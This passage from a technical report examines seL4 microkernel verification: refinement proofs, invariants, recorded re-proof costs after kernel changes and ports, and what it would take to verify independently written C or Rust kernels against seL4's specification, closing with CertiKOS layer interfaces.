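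The repository also contains general libraries for reasoning about programs, and all three candidates could use most of them. The seL4 team's calculation of how long each system call can take in the worst case is outside the repository. It was done on the compiled kernel, so its results don't apply to different code.

### Why results about the specification carry over

Many of the properties proved about the specification are Hoare triples, statements of the form "if P holds before a step, Q holds after it". Suppose the abstract specification satisfies such a triple and a candidate kernel takes a step from s to s′. Let σ be an abstract state with R(σ, s) and P(σ). By the step condition of forward simulation, there is a σ′ with

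σ → σ′ and R(σ′, s′).

The triple covers every abstract step, including this one, so Q(σ′) holds. The candidate's new state therefore represents an abstract state that satisfies Q. The argument uses only the refinement proof, so it works for any language and data structures the candidate uses.

However, the conclusion is about σ′, and restating it for s′ requires a function from concrete to abstract states, like those of Daum and colleagues. Proofcraft's *Abstract datatype for the executable specification* (2023) defines one for seL4's executable specification on 64-bit Arm and is 1,755 lines long. A candidate with new data structures would need its own function.

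Integrity is a good example of a property that would not have to be proved again. Suppose threads t₁ and t₂ communicate through an endpoint. A system designer writes a policy that gives one label to t₁ and everything it controls, a second to t₂ and everything it controls, and a third to the endpoint. The policy lets t₁'s label send to the endpoint and t₂'s label receive from it. Under the integrity theorem, the kernel acting on t₁'s behalf may change t₁'s own objects and wake t₂ if t₂ is waiting for a message, but it may not change t₂'s private memory.

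A companion theorem, authority confinement, shows that t₁ never acquires more authority than the policy gives it. It holds only for a sensible policy, in which no label can pass capabilities to another and the running thread does not control another label's objects. Together, the two theorems cover any number of steps.

The integrity and confinement theorems both assume the general invariants of the abstract specification, which the functional correctness proof had already established. According to Klein and colleagues, proving the two theorems took 7.4 person-months, about a tenth of what they would have expected for a proof directly on the C code. None of that work would have to be redone for a candidate kernel.

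The seL4 confidentiality proof, which took 20.4 person-months, carries over only to a new kernel that refines the deterministic specification, including its scheduling decisions. A kernel with a different scheduler would need a new deterministic version of the specification. The seL4 team took 18.5 person-months to make their version and repair the proofs that depended on it, though they also had to invent the method.

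The confidentiality theorem has assumptions that the grader would have to check again. Some concern the system's configuration, such as disabling all interrupts except the timer's, and don't depend on the kernel's implementation. The model also assumes that programs can get information only from registers and readable memory. This does depend on the implementation, because the kernel must clear any other source of information when it switches between partitions, the groups of programs that the system isolates from one another. A new kernel could fail to do this and still satisfy the theorem.

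Recent work has brought more of this hardware state into the proofs. The abstracts for the annual seL4 summit (seL4, 2026) include a talk by Ryan Barry of Proofcraft on extending the security proofs to 64-bit Arm. The extension had to deal with virtual processors and floating-point units, whose contents can stay in physical registers after a switch.

The capDL proof changes only when the abstract specification does. In July 2025, for example, L4.verified updated the proof for the new capability for signalling other processor cores. A result built on capDL also holds for a candidate without being proved again. It shows that a model of the program that sets up a system either reaches the intended arrangement of objects and capabilities or stops.

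### Which invariants survive

Invariants took most of the effort in the original proof. Klein and colleagues divide them into four kinds:

- Low-level memory invariants state, for example, that no object sits at address 0 and that objects do not overlap.
- Typing invariants state that every reference the kernel might use leads to an object of the right type. A capability for a thread must point to a thread control block.
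- Data structure invariants state that back links in lists point to the right entries, that lists end properly and that they contain no loops.
- Algorithmic invariants depend on how seL4 works. For example, if a reply capability for a thread exists, that thread must be waiting for a reply.

The algorithmic invariants were the most complex and took the most work. Many of them exist because seL4 lets programs delete objects and reuse their memory for something else. If a reference to the old object survived, the kernel might later treat part of a page table as a thread. Searching all of memory for such references would be slow, so seL4 only checks that the capability for the memory region has no children in the derivation tree.

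Three invariants explain why this small check is enough:

1. If an object is live, meaning that it contains references to other objects, some capability to it exists.
2. If a capability for untyped memory covers part of another capability's region, it descends from that other capability.
3. If a capability points to an object inside an untyped region, it descends from the capability for that region.

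Suppose the capability u for a region has no children, but the region still contains a live thread. The first invariant implies that a capability c to the thread exists. The third implies that c descends from u, which contradicts the check that u has no children. The second invariant rules out a smaller untyped capability that could be used to allocate the same memory again.

No other object can still refer to the thread. In seL4, if object x refers to object y, then y has a reference that leads back to x, directly or indirectly. A thread with such a reference would be live, and the preceding argument showed that this thread is not. The kernel can therefore reuse the region safely.

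These statements mention only objects, capabilities and the derivation tree, which all exist in the abstract specification, so a candidate kernel inherits them. But the executable specification performs the check by comparing pointers in a linked list, and further invariants guarantee that this comparison gives the right answer about the tree. A kernel without the list doesn't need those invariants.

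In 2009, seL4 had about 75 invariants on the abstract specification, about 80 on the executable specification and none on the C code. The same-design kernel can reuse both sets, but the new-design and Rust kernels can reuse only the abstract invariants. Some files of abstract invariants are shared across processor architectures and others are specific to one, so how much can be reused also depends on which architecture the grader chooses.

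The reused invariants help with the candidate's own proof. For example, under the specification's typing invariant, a thread capability always leads to a thread. If the candidate's state relation links each of its capabilities to an abstract capability and each of its thread records to an abstract thread, the prover can conclude that the candidate's thread capability leads to one of its thread records without proving a separate invariant.

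seL4's *Design Spec Refinement Proof* builds on the abstract invariants in the same way, but it mixes in the definitions and proofs of the executable specification's invariants. A new-design author could not simply take the proof and swap the invariants.

### Proofs that follow function boundaries

The refinement theorem covers thousands of lines of code, which is too much to handle in a single proof, so the team split the forward simulation proof by function. Most C functions have counterparts in both specifications, and the team proved that each pair corresponds.

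Cock and colleagues define this correspondence between an abstract function a and a concrete function c. It has a precondition for each side, P and P′, and a relation r between return values. For all states with R(σ, s), P(σ) and P′(s), two things must hold:

- if c can end in state s′ with return value v′, then a can end in some σ′ with some v, such that R(σ′, s′) and r(v, v′);
- if c can fail, a can fail too.

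Failure includes events such as a kernel panic or a false assertion. Because of the second condition, proving that the abstract specification never fails also proves that the layers below it never fail.

Provers can build a correspondence proof from smaller ones. Suppose the specification does *a* and then *b*, while the code does *c* and then *d*. If *a* corresponds to *c* and *b* corresponds to *d*, the two sequences correspond, provided that *a* and *c* establish the conditions that *b* and *d* need. Provers can reuse a result about a small function wherever that function appears, and several people can work on the proof without each understanding the whole kernel.

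Winwood and colleagues show how much this helps with *cteMove*, a function that moves a capability from one slot to another. Its C code follows the executable specification almost line by line. When they gave the whole function to an automatic tool that generates the conditions to prove, it produced a 377-line formula, which grew to 800 lines once they expanded the specification. When they instead matched the C code to the specification statement by statement, they needed only 25 lines of proof script.

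The method relies on points in the middle of a function where the state relation holds again. A candidate kernel might look up and check two capabilities before it changes anything, while the specification finishes with one before it looks up the other. The state relation then doesn't hold at any point within that block, so the prover must either show that the reordering makes no difference or prove the whole block at once.

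A candidate kernel whose code is divided into functions differently can still pass, as seL4's own fast path for messages did, but the proof needs new lemmas. A developer who wants less proof work therefore has a strong reason to copy seL4's function boundaries, even where the specification doesn't require them.

The same-design kernel can gain the most. Winwood and colleagues found that the difficulty of verifying a C function depended on how far it differed from its executable counterpart and very little on how complicated the operation was. Deleting a capability, the most intricate operation in seL4, was straightforward to verify at this stage. A much simpler operation that used one *memset* call to overwrite several objects was comparatively hard, because the specification treats the objects separately.

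The C proof could also use facts already established in the proof above it. In *cteMove*, the specification checks for null pointers where the C code does not. The executable specification had already been shown never to fail, so the C proof could assume that the two slots existed. Someone writing a new design starts without these facts. They could write an executable specification for the new design, prove the difficult invariants there, and then connect the C code to it. The grading theorem doesn't require a middle layer, but the original team found that such a layer kept invariant proofs out of the C stage.

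### What the proofs cost, and what a new kernel might cost

The seL4 team spent about 8 person-years on the first refinement, from the abstract to the executable specification, and just under 3 on the second, from the executable specification to C. About 80% of the effort on the first refinement, or 6.4 person-years, went into invariants. That leaves 1.6 person-years for showing that the two specifications correspond.

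Winwood and colleagues report that each person verified three or four functions a week in the second stage. At that rate, the kernel's 518 functions would take roughly 130 to 170 person-weeks, which agrees with the reported total.

Another 9 person-years went into general work, including the model of C, proof libraries and automation. Anyone who writes another C kernel can use much of this. Klein and colleagues therefore estimated that a similar verification of a new kernel, using the same methods, would take 6 person-years, plus about 2 to design and write the kernel.

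That estimate is for a kernel with a new abstract specification, which would need new abstract invariants. A candidate graded against seL4's specification can reuse the existing ones. The team did not break down its invariant effort by layer, so the saving can only be estimated roughly. If the 6 person-years split in the same proportions as the original 11, the first refinement would take 4.4 person-years, including 3.5 for invariants. If each invariant took about the same effort, the abstract ones would account for 1.7 of those 3.5. Without that work, the new-design kernel would need about 4.3 person-years of proof. The same-design kernel would need only the second refinement, which would take about 1.6 person-years.

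These numbers could easily be too low, because the original team was free to change the specifications during the proof. The first refinement proof led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. About half fixed errors, and the rest made the proof more convenient. Klein and colleagues consider this freedom essential to finishing in the time available. The later C proof led to another 34 changes that added implementation limits to the specifications, such as the largest permitted address-space identifier.

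A candidate's author has to meet awkward requirements that the original team could have relaxed. All these figures are also for human experts. AI systems that write proofs may change the effort required, but they would not change what has to be proved.

### C candidates and their tools

A parser has to translate C code into Isabelle's logic before anyone can prove something about it. seL4's parser accepts a large part of C99. It models memory as a function from addresses to bytes, so it can handle pointer arithmetic and other low-level techniques that kernels use. For each use of a pointer, it generates a condition to prove, for example that the pointer is not null and is correctly aligned.

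The parser leaves out some common features. In the version that Klein and colleagues describe, a kernel may not use:

- the address of a local variable;
- calls through function pointers;
- *goto* statements, or *switch* cases that run on into the next case;
- C's own unions and bitfields.

The rule against taking the address of a local variable has the widest effect. C programmers often pass a function the address of a local variable so that the function can write a large result there. The proof tools store local variables separately from memory, which makes automation easier but means those variables have no addresses. The seL4 programmers used global variables instead when they had to. A candidate kernel written in ordinary C style could be correct and still need rewriting before its proof can start.

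The seL4 team wrote a generator for bitfields, which pack several small values into one word. It takes a description of the layout and produces the C functions, their specifications and the proofs that the functions match the specifications. Winwood and colleagues counted 7,700 lines from this tool among the 50,000 in the C proof. Someone writing a kernel with a new design could give the generator new layouts and get that part of the proof without writing it.

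The new-design author could also use AutoCorres, a tool in the L4.verified collection that converts parsed C into higher-level functions and proves the conversion sound. In a talk in seL4's 2026 abstracts, Daniel Neshyba-Rowe of Lewis & Clark College describes a proof that used its successor, AutoCorres2, on C code from outside the kernel, an implementation of the network protocol UDP. AutoCorres2 produced a usable model, but the researchers had to work out by hand which pointers could refer to the same memory, and they changed some of the code to simplify the proof.

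A proof about C still depends on the compiler, because the processor runs the compiled binary. The seL4 team removed this dependence with an automatic check that works function by function:

1. A tool in HOL4, a proof assistant closely related to Isabelle, uses a detailed model of the Arm processor to work out what each compiled function does.
2. Other tools translate this result and the Isabelle version of the C function into a common graph language.
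3. Two automatic solvers try to prove that the compiled function refines the C function. For loops, the tool looks for points where the two executions line up.

This check would be run on the binaries of both C candidates. The check can use facts from the C proof, so that proof has to come first. When the team compiled with GCC at a low optimisation level, the check succeeded for every function in the original verification except those containing special hardware instructions. At the usual, higher level, it succeeded for 214 of 266 functions. Of the other 52, 23 were hardware functions with no meaning in C, 15 contained code inlined from those functions, one had a nested loop and 13 failed outright.

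A different kernel could run into different failures, and its author would have to adjust the code, accept slower compiled code or improve the tool. According to the 2026 abstracts, Nick Spinale of the Colias Group is extending and generalising the tools.

As a possible alternative, the team compiled seL4 with CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked correctness proof, and needed only small changes. But CompCert's proof is in Coq and the kernel's is in Isabelle, and the two use different definitions of C. seL4 also turns integers into pointers, which the team believed CompCert's theorem did not cover. The first kernel compiled this way crashed because of an assumption in its linker scripts, which tell the build tools where to place code in memory.

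### A Rust candidate

The C parser cannot process the Rust kernel. The most direct replacement would be a formal definition in Isabelle of the part of Rust that the kernel uses, with a translator and a refinement framework like the one for C. Building these would repeat some of the 9 person-years of general work that the C candidates can reuse.

Another option is a Rust verifier based on a different logic. Someone would then have to restate the abstract specification in that logic, or prove that the verifier's model of Rust matches the one in Isabelle. The seL4 team faced a similar gap between CompCert and Isabelle and chose to compare the compiled binary with their own C model instead.

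That choice suggests a third approach, which avoids defining Rust. Klein and colleagues point out that once the binary check works, it no longer matters where the model of the source code came from. They could have written it by hand, and it could have looked nothing like the C code, as long as the check proved that the binary refined it. A Rust author could therefore write an Isabelle model of each function, prove that the models refine the abstract specification, and check the compiled kernel against them. No one would have to trust the Rust compiler or a definition of Rust.

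Klein and colleagues give no example of this approach, and the practical obstacles may be large. The tool must match functions in the model with functions in the binary, and heavy inlining already caused failures with GCC. The tool also relies on information about how compiled functions pass arguments and use the stack, so a compiler with different conventions could require more work on it.

Rust's type system would remove only some of the proof work. It can enforce part of the low-level memory and typing invariants, but the algorithmic invariants took the most effort to prove. seL4's typing invariants are also stronger than those of an ordinary type system, since they may limit a value to a certain number of bits and must hold while the kernel turns memory from one type of object into another. Rust stops a program that tries to read past the end of an array. This is safer than letting the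 program continue, but the grading theorem allows neither outcome, so the kernel's author would still have to prove that every array access stays within bounds.

All three candidates also need some assembly code, for example to save registers and change hardware settings. New assembly code would need its own review, because the seL4 proof's assumptions were about different instructions.

### Replacing the derivation list

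The capability derivation tree illustrates how a single new data structure affects the proofs. On 32-bit Arm, seL4 stores each capability in a 16-byte slot. The capability takes 8 bytes, and the other 8 hold pointers to the previous and next slots in the derivation list. Each capability comes before everything derived from it in the list, and a little extra information shows where each branch of the tree ends.

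Suppose B and D derive from A, and C derives from B. The list is then A, B, C, D. A new-design kernel might store the tree directly, with three pointers in each slot:

| Capability | Parent | First child | Next sibling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | B | none |
| B | A | C | D |
| C | B | none | none |
| D | A | none | none |

The part of the state relation that concerns the tree must be replaced. For the list, it requires the capabilities after a capability A, up to the end of A's branch, to be exactly A's descendants in the specification. The new relation is simpler. It requires every parent pointer to agree with the specification's map from slots to their parents.

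The new proof does not need the list's data structure invariants either, so it no longer has to show that back links are correct or that the branch information matches the tree. But the child and sibling pointers repeat information in the parent pointers, so the proof needs new invariants stating that the two are consistent. Starting from a slot's first child, following the sibling pointers must visit every slot with that parent exactly once and then stop. Empty slots must not appear in the tree. The specification's tree has no loops, so the new relation guarantees that the parent pointers have none either.

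Every kernel operation, including those unrelated to capabilities, must preserve the new invariants. The L4.verified libraries include *crunch*, a tool that proves many such facts automatically by working through the functions that an operation calls. Operations that change the tree would need manual proofs.

Several correspondence lemmas would also have to be proved again. They cover the functions that insert, move and delete capabilities, the loop that revokes them, and the test for whether a capability has children. In the new implementation, that test reads the first-child pointer, so its proof should be easier. At the C level, the author would have to replace the relation that equates the list pointers in the executable specification with those in the C code.

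Moving a capability becomes harder. Suppose B moves from slot 2 to slot 9. In the list, *cteMove* copies B's entry and then updates A's next pointer and C's previous pointer. In the new tree, the kernel must update A's first-child pointer and the parent pointer of every child of B, because the specification's map must now give slot 9 as each child's parent. If B has 500 children, the tree needs 501 pointer updates, while the list still needs two.

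The 25-line proof of *cteMove* then cannot be reused. The new function contains a loop, so its author must find a property that holds on every pass and prove that the loop ends. Partway through, some children point to slot 2 and others to slot 9, so the state relation does not hold until the loop finishes. The kernel must also delay interrupts until then.

The abstract invariants about descendants, including the three that make deletion safe, still hold despite all this, and the proofs of integrity and capDL refinement remain valid. If the rest of the candidate follows seL4's design, many lemmas about scheduling and messages could also be reused, with repairs where they refer to the layout of a slot.

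The slot's size is a more serious problem. Three four-byte pointers and an eight-byte capability take 20 bytes, but the specification allots 16 bytes to each slot. Under the specification, a program with 4,096 bytes of free memory may create a table of 256 slots, but only 204 slots of 20 bytes would fit. The candidate would have to refuse a request that the specification requires it to accept, so refinement would not hold.

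The number 16 also appears in the existing state relation. General Dynamics C4 Systems' *StateRelation* (2014) calculates the address of a slot as

address of the table + 16 × number of the slot.

The candidate's author can write a new state relation with a different number. This would correct the address calculation, but programs would still run out of room in the table.

Packing the pointers more tightly does not help much. Slots start at multiples of 16, so a 32-bit address needs only 28 bits, but three such addresses take 84 bits and the slot has only 64 free. Twenty-bit slot numbers would fit but would limit the kernel to about a million slots, or 16 megabytes of capability tables.

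The author could instead keep the three pointers in a separate table that the kernel reserves at start-up. In the worst case, programs turn all their memory into capability slots, and each 16-byte slot needs another 12 bytes in the table, so the kernel would have to set aside 12 of every 28 bytes, or 43% of the memory. With a smaller reserve, the kernel could run out of space for derivation records when the specification requires a program's request to succeed.

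## What has it cost to re-prove seL4 after changes to its code?

seL4 has kept changing since 2009, and whenever someone changes verified code, someone has to repair the proofs. An automated suite rechecks them after every commit and shows which parts no longer hold. Klein and colleagues recorded what several of these repairs cost, although they had no general formula for predicting the cost of a change.

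The most useful cases for grading are those in which the code changed but the abstract specification did not. The team then had to prove that different code met an existing specification, as a candidate's author would. When the specification changed too, part of the effort went into describing and proving new behaviour, which a candidate's author would not have to do.

### The message-passing fastpath

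Programs on seL4 depend on messages for nearly everything, so the kernel contains a second, faster implementation of two system calls. *Call* sends a request and waits for the answer. *ReplyWait*, which servers use, answers one client and then waits for the next request. The ordinary code for these calls, known as the slow path, handles every case. The fastpath handles only the most common one, which has four conditions:

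- the receiver is already waiting for the message;
- its priority is high enough for it to run immediately;
- the message fits in the processor's registers;
- the message carries no capabilities.

Both calls enter the fastpath first. The first half of its code checks the conditions, and the second half delivers the message. If a check fails, the kernel starts the call again on the slow path. On the team's Arm test board, *Call* took 220 processor cycles on the fastpath and 1,522 on the slow path.

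The fastpath gets some of its speed by leaving awkward cases to the slow path. For example, its capability lookup does not distinguish between two kinds of error, because the slow path repeats the lookup and produces the right error message.

The fastpath also works in a different order from the slow path. On the slow path, *ReplyWait* is a complete *Reply* followed by a complete *Wait*, so the kernel answers the first client before it looks up the endpoint where the next request will arrive. The fastpath does all its lookups and checks before it changes anything, because it could not safely pass a half-finished call to the slow path. It then updates the kernel's records in its own order.

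This reordering made the proof harder, because there were few points at which the states of the two versions were easy to relate. The team therefore wrote an executable specification of the fastpath directly in Isabelle and proved that the C code refines it. They then proved that this specification refines the existing executable specification of the whole kernel. Klein and colleagues call this a "sideways" refinement, because both specifications have the same level of detail. If M_F is the machine defined by the executable specification with the fastpath added, the chain is

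M_C refines M_F, M_F refines M_E, and M_E refines M_A.

The team already had the proof that M_E refines M_A and could use it as it stood.

The sideways proof had to show that *ReplyWait* could look up the endpoint early. Replying deletes a single-use reply capability, so in principle the later lookup could read something that the reply had just changed. Let s be the state before the reply and s′ the state after it. The team identified the part of the capability state that the lookup depends on, d(s), and proved that the lookup is a function g of that part alone. They also proved, as a Hoare triple, that replying does not change it, so d(s′) = d(s). Therefore

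lookup(s′) = g(d(s′)) = g(d(s)) = lookup(s).

The order of the writes needed a different argument. The team split each version into three programs, one for the registers of the two threads, one for the scheduler's state, and one for everything else. Each program works on its own part of the state, so the way their steps interleave does not affect the result. The team then proved that each of the fastpath's three programs is equivalent to its slow-path counterpart, which dealt with most of the reordering. A prover could instead swap neighbouring writes one pair at a time, since writes to separate parts of the state can change places without affecting the result, but reversing the order of ten writes would take 45 swaps, each with its own conditions.

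The two fastpath functions total 287 lines of C. Their proof has 5,913 lines, about half for each of the two new refinements. That is about 21 lines of proof per line of C, compared with about 19 for the original refinement proofs. One experienced engineer, working part time over seven months, completed the fastpath proof in roughly 5 person-months, or about 57 lines of C per person-month. The original proofs took 11 person-years, or 66 lines of C per person-month.

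The second implementation took slightly more effort per line to verify than the first, even though the existing proofs were available. Part of the effort went into new proof techniques, which later work could reuse. The fastpath functions were also the longest stretches of C that the team had verified without breaking them up.

Experts had written and measured seL4's message-passing code before it was verified, and a one-way message took 224 cycles. The verifiers then found a few corner cases that the code handled wrongly, and the extra checks raised the time to 259 cycles. Later optimisation brought the verified version down to 227 cycles, while the best unverified version took 188. Klein and colleagues saw no fundamental obstacle to verifying the faster code, but the best code differs between processor generations, and a small gain may not justify another proof.

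A proof of an independently written kernel could reuse less of the existing proofs than the fastpath proof did. The fastpath and the slow path use the same threads, queues and capability tables, so the proof relating them did not have to translate between different data structures, and the invariants on those structures were already available. The fastpath could also leave every complicated case to verified code, whereas an independently written kernel has to handle all of them itself.

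The programmers had made the fastpath easier to verify, too. Kernel developers usually write such code in assembly, but the seL4 team used C so that their proof tools could read it. They also divided the code into small functions, which gave the prover natural places to split the proof. The compiler merges these functions again.

### Why small changes can be expensive

The fastpath falls in the middle of the range of costs that Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 and 2014:

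| Change | Abstract specification | Time to write | Time to re-prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | Unchanged | About 1 day | 2–3 days |
| Fastpath | Unchanged | Not reported | 5 person-months |
| Scheduler redesign | Unchanged in its nondeterministic form | Not reported | 9 person-months |
| System call that combines existing calls | One new call | 1 day | Less than a week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Large additions | Several person-months | 1.5–2 person-years |
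| Reply capabilities | Changed | Not reported | About 1 person-year |

Local optimisations took little effort to re-prove because they didn't change the invariants, and the effort was roughly proportional to the size of the optimisation. The proofs sometimes saved programming work. In one case, the verifiers used what they knew from the invariants to reduce an optimisation from about 20 lines of code to one.

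The scheduler redesign is the best guide to what happens when a candidate kernel organises its data differently. seL4 originally left blocked threads in the queue of threads ready to run, since they would probably wake again soon, and the scheduler removed them when it came across them. In the worst case, it had to remove every thread in the system before it found one that could run, which took too long for real-time use. In the new design, the queue never contains blocked threads, and the kernel moves at most one thread at the end of a time slice. Both designs satisfy the nondeterministic specification, which lets the kernel run any runnable thread next.

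The redesign broke a few existing invariants and needed a new one, that every thread in the ready queue is runnable. The change affected almost every part of the kernel that deals with the scheduler, including the message-passing code. The proof took 9 person-months, nearly twice as many as the fastpath.

Changes to the specification show the same pattern. The new system call took little work to re-prove because it ran a short, fixed sequence of existing calls. Adding interrupts, page tables and address spaces was a far larger change, which modified 12% of the Haskell code and added another 37%. The old invariants needed only minor adjustments, but the new features required many new invariants, and every kernel operation had to preserve them. The proof work took about 32% as much time as the team had already spent on verification.

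Adding reply capabilities took the most proof work for the size of the change. It affected less than 5% of the code but required about 17% as much effort as the original proof. Until then, the kernel had created and deleted capabilities only under carefully controlled conditions. A reply capability appears during a message and disappears as soon as the receiver uses it, so the team had to prove those conditions along many new paths through the code. Some of the conditions were false on those paths, so the team had to write special-case proofs or change existing invariants, and then prove each changed invariant again for the whole kernel.

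The amount of code is therefore a poor predictor of re-proof effort. Heiser's rule of thumb is that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size. If code size is a fair substitute for specification size, adding 5% should take about 10% more effort, and adding 37% should take about 88% more. Reply capabilities took well over the predicted effort, and the page-table work took far less. The number of existing invariants a change disturbed mattered more than the amount of code.

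### The mixed-criticality version

The largest extension so far is the mixed-criticality configuration, which lets urgent and less urgent programs share a processor with firm limits on the time each may use. McInerney (2024), in *seL4 verification*, lists what made it hard to verify. It adds about 15% more code, two new kinds of kernel object and several new system calls. It also made many existing functions much longer, affected old invariants and required new ones.

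One of McInerney's examples is a loop that manages a program's processor time. The kernel keeps a list of refills for each time budget. Each refill is an amount of processor time that becomes available at a certain moment. The first refill must contain at least twice the kernel's own worst-case execution time. If it is too small, the kernel merges it with the next refill and repeats this until the first refill is large enough.

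Suppose the minimum is 20 microseconds and the refills are 8, 7 and 10. The kernel merges the first two to get 15, then adds the third to get 25 and stops. With refills of 8, 7 and 3, it would run out of refills at 18. To prove that the merging loop always ends properly, the verifiers needed a new invariant that every budget is at least the minimum. They also had to rule out arithmetic overflow during merging and relate the circular buffer of refills to a plain list.

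Proofcraft (2026), a company that specialises in seL4 verification, announced in June 2026 that it had completed the functional correctness proof for this configuration on RISC-V. The work had begun by 2023, and in March 2026 Heiser still expected it to finish in 2027. Proofcraft called the effort "considerable" but gave no figure in person-years. It will next port the proof to 64-bit Arm.

Extensions can also break proofs that seem to have little to do with them. Researchers at UNSW Sydney are extending seL4 with time protection, which stops programs from leaking information through the timing of their actions. In seL4's 2026 summit abstracts, Rob Sison says that the project had broken many of the existing correctness proofs. To remove the main cause, the team had to rethink how it verified a key part of the mechanism.

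### New processors and new boards

The specifications for different architectures share most of their text, so a port mainly affects page tables and other hardware features, and the proofs about them.

The proof for 64-bit RISC-V reached the C code in June 2020, with funding from the German company HENSOLDT Cyber. The proof for the compiled binary followed in May 2021. The tools for the binary proof run automatically, but the team had to extend them considerably. According to microkerneldude's *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code*, a post on Heiser's blog, the number of states the solvers must consider grows exponentially with the processor's word size, and the earlier tools had handled only 32-bit words. The team completed the integrity proof three months later, according to microkerneldude's *seL4 integrity enforcement proved for RISC-V* (2021).

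A reader asked Heiser in 2021 how much of the RISC-V work would help with 64-bit Arm, and what that port would cost. Heiser replied on microkerneldude that the binary check "wouldn't be too bad", but that the functional correctness proof, which Proofcraft had already started, still needed "a few person-years" of highly specialised work. Proofcraft announced that proof in April 2024, the integrity proof in April 2025 and the confidentiality proof on 21 August 2026.

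Heiser's figure is imprecise but useful because the conditions were so favourable. The design was the same, the verifiers were experts, and they could start from complete proofs for other architectures. They still had several person-years of work left, compared with 11 for the original kernel.

Proofcraft has been trying to reduce this work by separating the parts of each proof that apply to every architecture from those that apply to only one. McInerney reported that by 2024 the company had done this for the invariants of the abstract specification and was working on the refinement proofs. This order is more helpful for a candidate kernel, because the abstract invariants would carry over to it whatever its design.

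Even a new circuit board used to require proof work. In *Reducing the reliance on verification experts for seL4 proofs*, Klein (2023) explains that the specification contained fixed values, such as the addresses of memory regions and devices on one board. Moving to another board with the same processor architecture took a few days to a few weeks of proof repairs. Each board then had its own version of the proofs to maintain, and a complete check took more than six hours.

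Klein's solution was to replace the fixed values with conditions. For example, the proof might require the start of physical memory to be a multiple of a certain power of two and to lie between two limits. The verifiers prove once that every value meeting the conditions is safe, and the build system then checks the values for each new board. This works well for addresses and sizes, but it is harder for features such as a floating-point unit because they change which code the kernel contains.

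In a summit abstract published by seL4 (2025), Klein reported that the share of supported Arm platforms with verification had risen from 13% to 90% in a year. One new platform had needed no work from verification experts. A grader could try the same method on the fixed object sizes that ruled out the 20-byte capability slot, but programs compiled for 16-byte slots would no longer be guaranteed to run.

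### What these costs predict for an outside kernel

The fastpath and the scheduler redesign are the most relevant cases, because the team proved that new code stayed within behaviour the specification already allowed. They suggest that the earlier estimates of 1.6 person-years for the same-design kernel and 4.3 for the new-design kernel are too low.

The estimate for the same-design kernel assumes that its code follows the executable specification closely. If its author reordered operations as freely as the fastpath does, and each line took as much effort to verify as the fastpath's, 8,700 lines of C would take about 12.6 person-years, more than the original proof took. The true figure would probably be lower, because there is less reason to reorder operations in most kernel code and the techniques used for the fastpath already exist. But the effort still depends heavily on the order of a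 candidate's operations, even if its data structures are identical to seL4's.

The 4.3 person-years for the new-design kernel would cover fewer than six changes like the scheduler redesign. An independently designed kernel could easily differ from seL4 in more than six such ways. But its author would verify all the differences together, so they wouldn't have to repair the same proof several times.

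The seL4 team also had advantages that an outside author would lack. They started each repair with a complete proof of a nearly identical kernel, which they knew well. As in the original proof, they could change the specification if a proof became too difficult. In Proofcraft's recent work on domain schedules, the same company proposed the new interface, wrote the code and proved it correct.

The recorded effort also leaves out changes that the team postponed or decided against. Kernel developers tried changes in an experimental branch and discussed them with the verifiers before adding them to the main version. In 2014, a redesign that let the kernel pause while revoking badged capabilities was still unverified because the proof would take significant effort. The team also accepted interrupt delays about ten times longer than seemed achievable. Shorter delays would have required more preemption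 points, and most of the extra invariants these needed would have been hard and time-consuming to prove. An outside author whose kernel already had those preemption points would have to prove the invariants or remove the points before the kernel could pass.

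## Are CertiKOS layer interfaces less tied to one implementation?

Re-proving seL4 took the most work when a change disturbed invariants that many kernel operations depended on. The CertiKOS team tried to keep such changes local by giving each small part of the kernel its own specification and hiding the part's data from all the code above it. If this works well enough, someone could replace one part, or eventually every part, without redoing the proofs about the rest.

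### How layers fit together

A layer interface, as Gu and colleagues defined it in 2015, consists of an abstract state and a set of primitives, which are the operations that code above the interface may call. Each primitive has a specification that relates the arguments, memory and abstract state before the call to the result, memory and abstract state after it. A module is a set of functions and variables in C or assembly. The layer judgement

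L₁ ⊢_R M : L₂

means that module M, running on interface L₁, implements interface L₂, with R as the state relation. A judgement with a machine-checked proof is a certified abstraction layer.

The kernel's page allocator is a simple example. Its data is a C array with 2²⁰ entries, one for each page of physical memory, and two modules turn this array into an allocator:

- The lower module has one function that reads whether a page is in use and another that sets this. Its state relation links the C array to an abstract table. The new interface contains the table and withdraws permission to touch the array, so higher code can reach the data only through the two functions.
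- The upper module has one function, *palloc*, which checks pages 0, 1, 2 and so on until it finds a free one, marks it as used and returns its number. It never touches memory directly, so its proof needs no new state relation.

Layers stack because the judgements compose. If L₁ ⊢_R M : L₂ and L₂ ⊢_S N : L₃, then the linked code M ⊕ N implements L₃ on L₁, and the state relation between L₁ and L₃ is the composition of R and S. Two modules on the same interface can also be combined, but only if they use the same state relation.

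That restriction prevents conflicts over shared data. A debugging module that wrote directly to the allocation array could break an invariant that *palloc* relies on, even if each module were correct on its own. Gu and colleagues therefore require such a module either to go through the interface that hides the array or to move below it, in which case the interface has to change. In a candidate kernel built on these layers, the same rule would require code like seL4's fastpath, which updates several kinds of kernel record together, to sit below every interface that hides one of them.

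### The deep specification claim

Gu and colleagues call a specification "deep" if it captures everything a client could need to know about any implementation. Their test is implementation independence. If M₁ and M₂ both implement interface L on top of L₀, then every program P that runs on L without getting stuck must have the same observable behaviour on L₀ whether it is linked with M₁ or M₂.

The observable behaviour is only whether the program stops, which code it returns, and which input and output events occur on the way. seL4's refinement theorem also compares registers and memory. The CertiKOS claim covers these indirectly because it applies to every program P, including one that reads a memory location and returns 0 or 1 depending on what it finds there. Any difference that a program can detect therefore changes the behaviour of some P.

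The claim follows from contextual refinement if the interface is deterministic. Contextual refinement means that every behaviour of P linked with M₁ on L₀ is also a behaviour of P on L. If each primitive in L has only one possible result, P has exactly one behaviour on L for any given external input. The linked program must have some behaviour, so it has that one. The same argument applies to M₂. Running forever counts as a behaviour, so a module that hangs where the specification returns a result does not refine the specification, and no separate termination theorem is needed.

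Determinism also makes the proofs easier. A grader wants to know that every step of the code matches a step of the specification. Gu and colleagues proved the easier converse, that for every step of the specification the code can reach a matching state. This would not be enough if the code could also do something else, but their assembly machine is deterministic, so the code can proceed in only one way.

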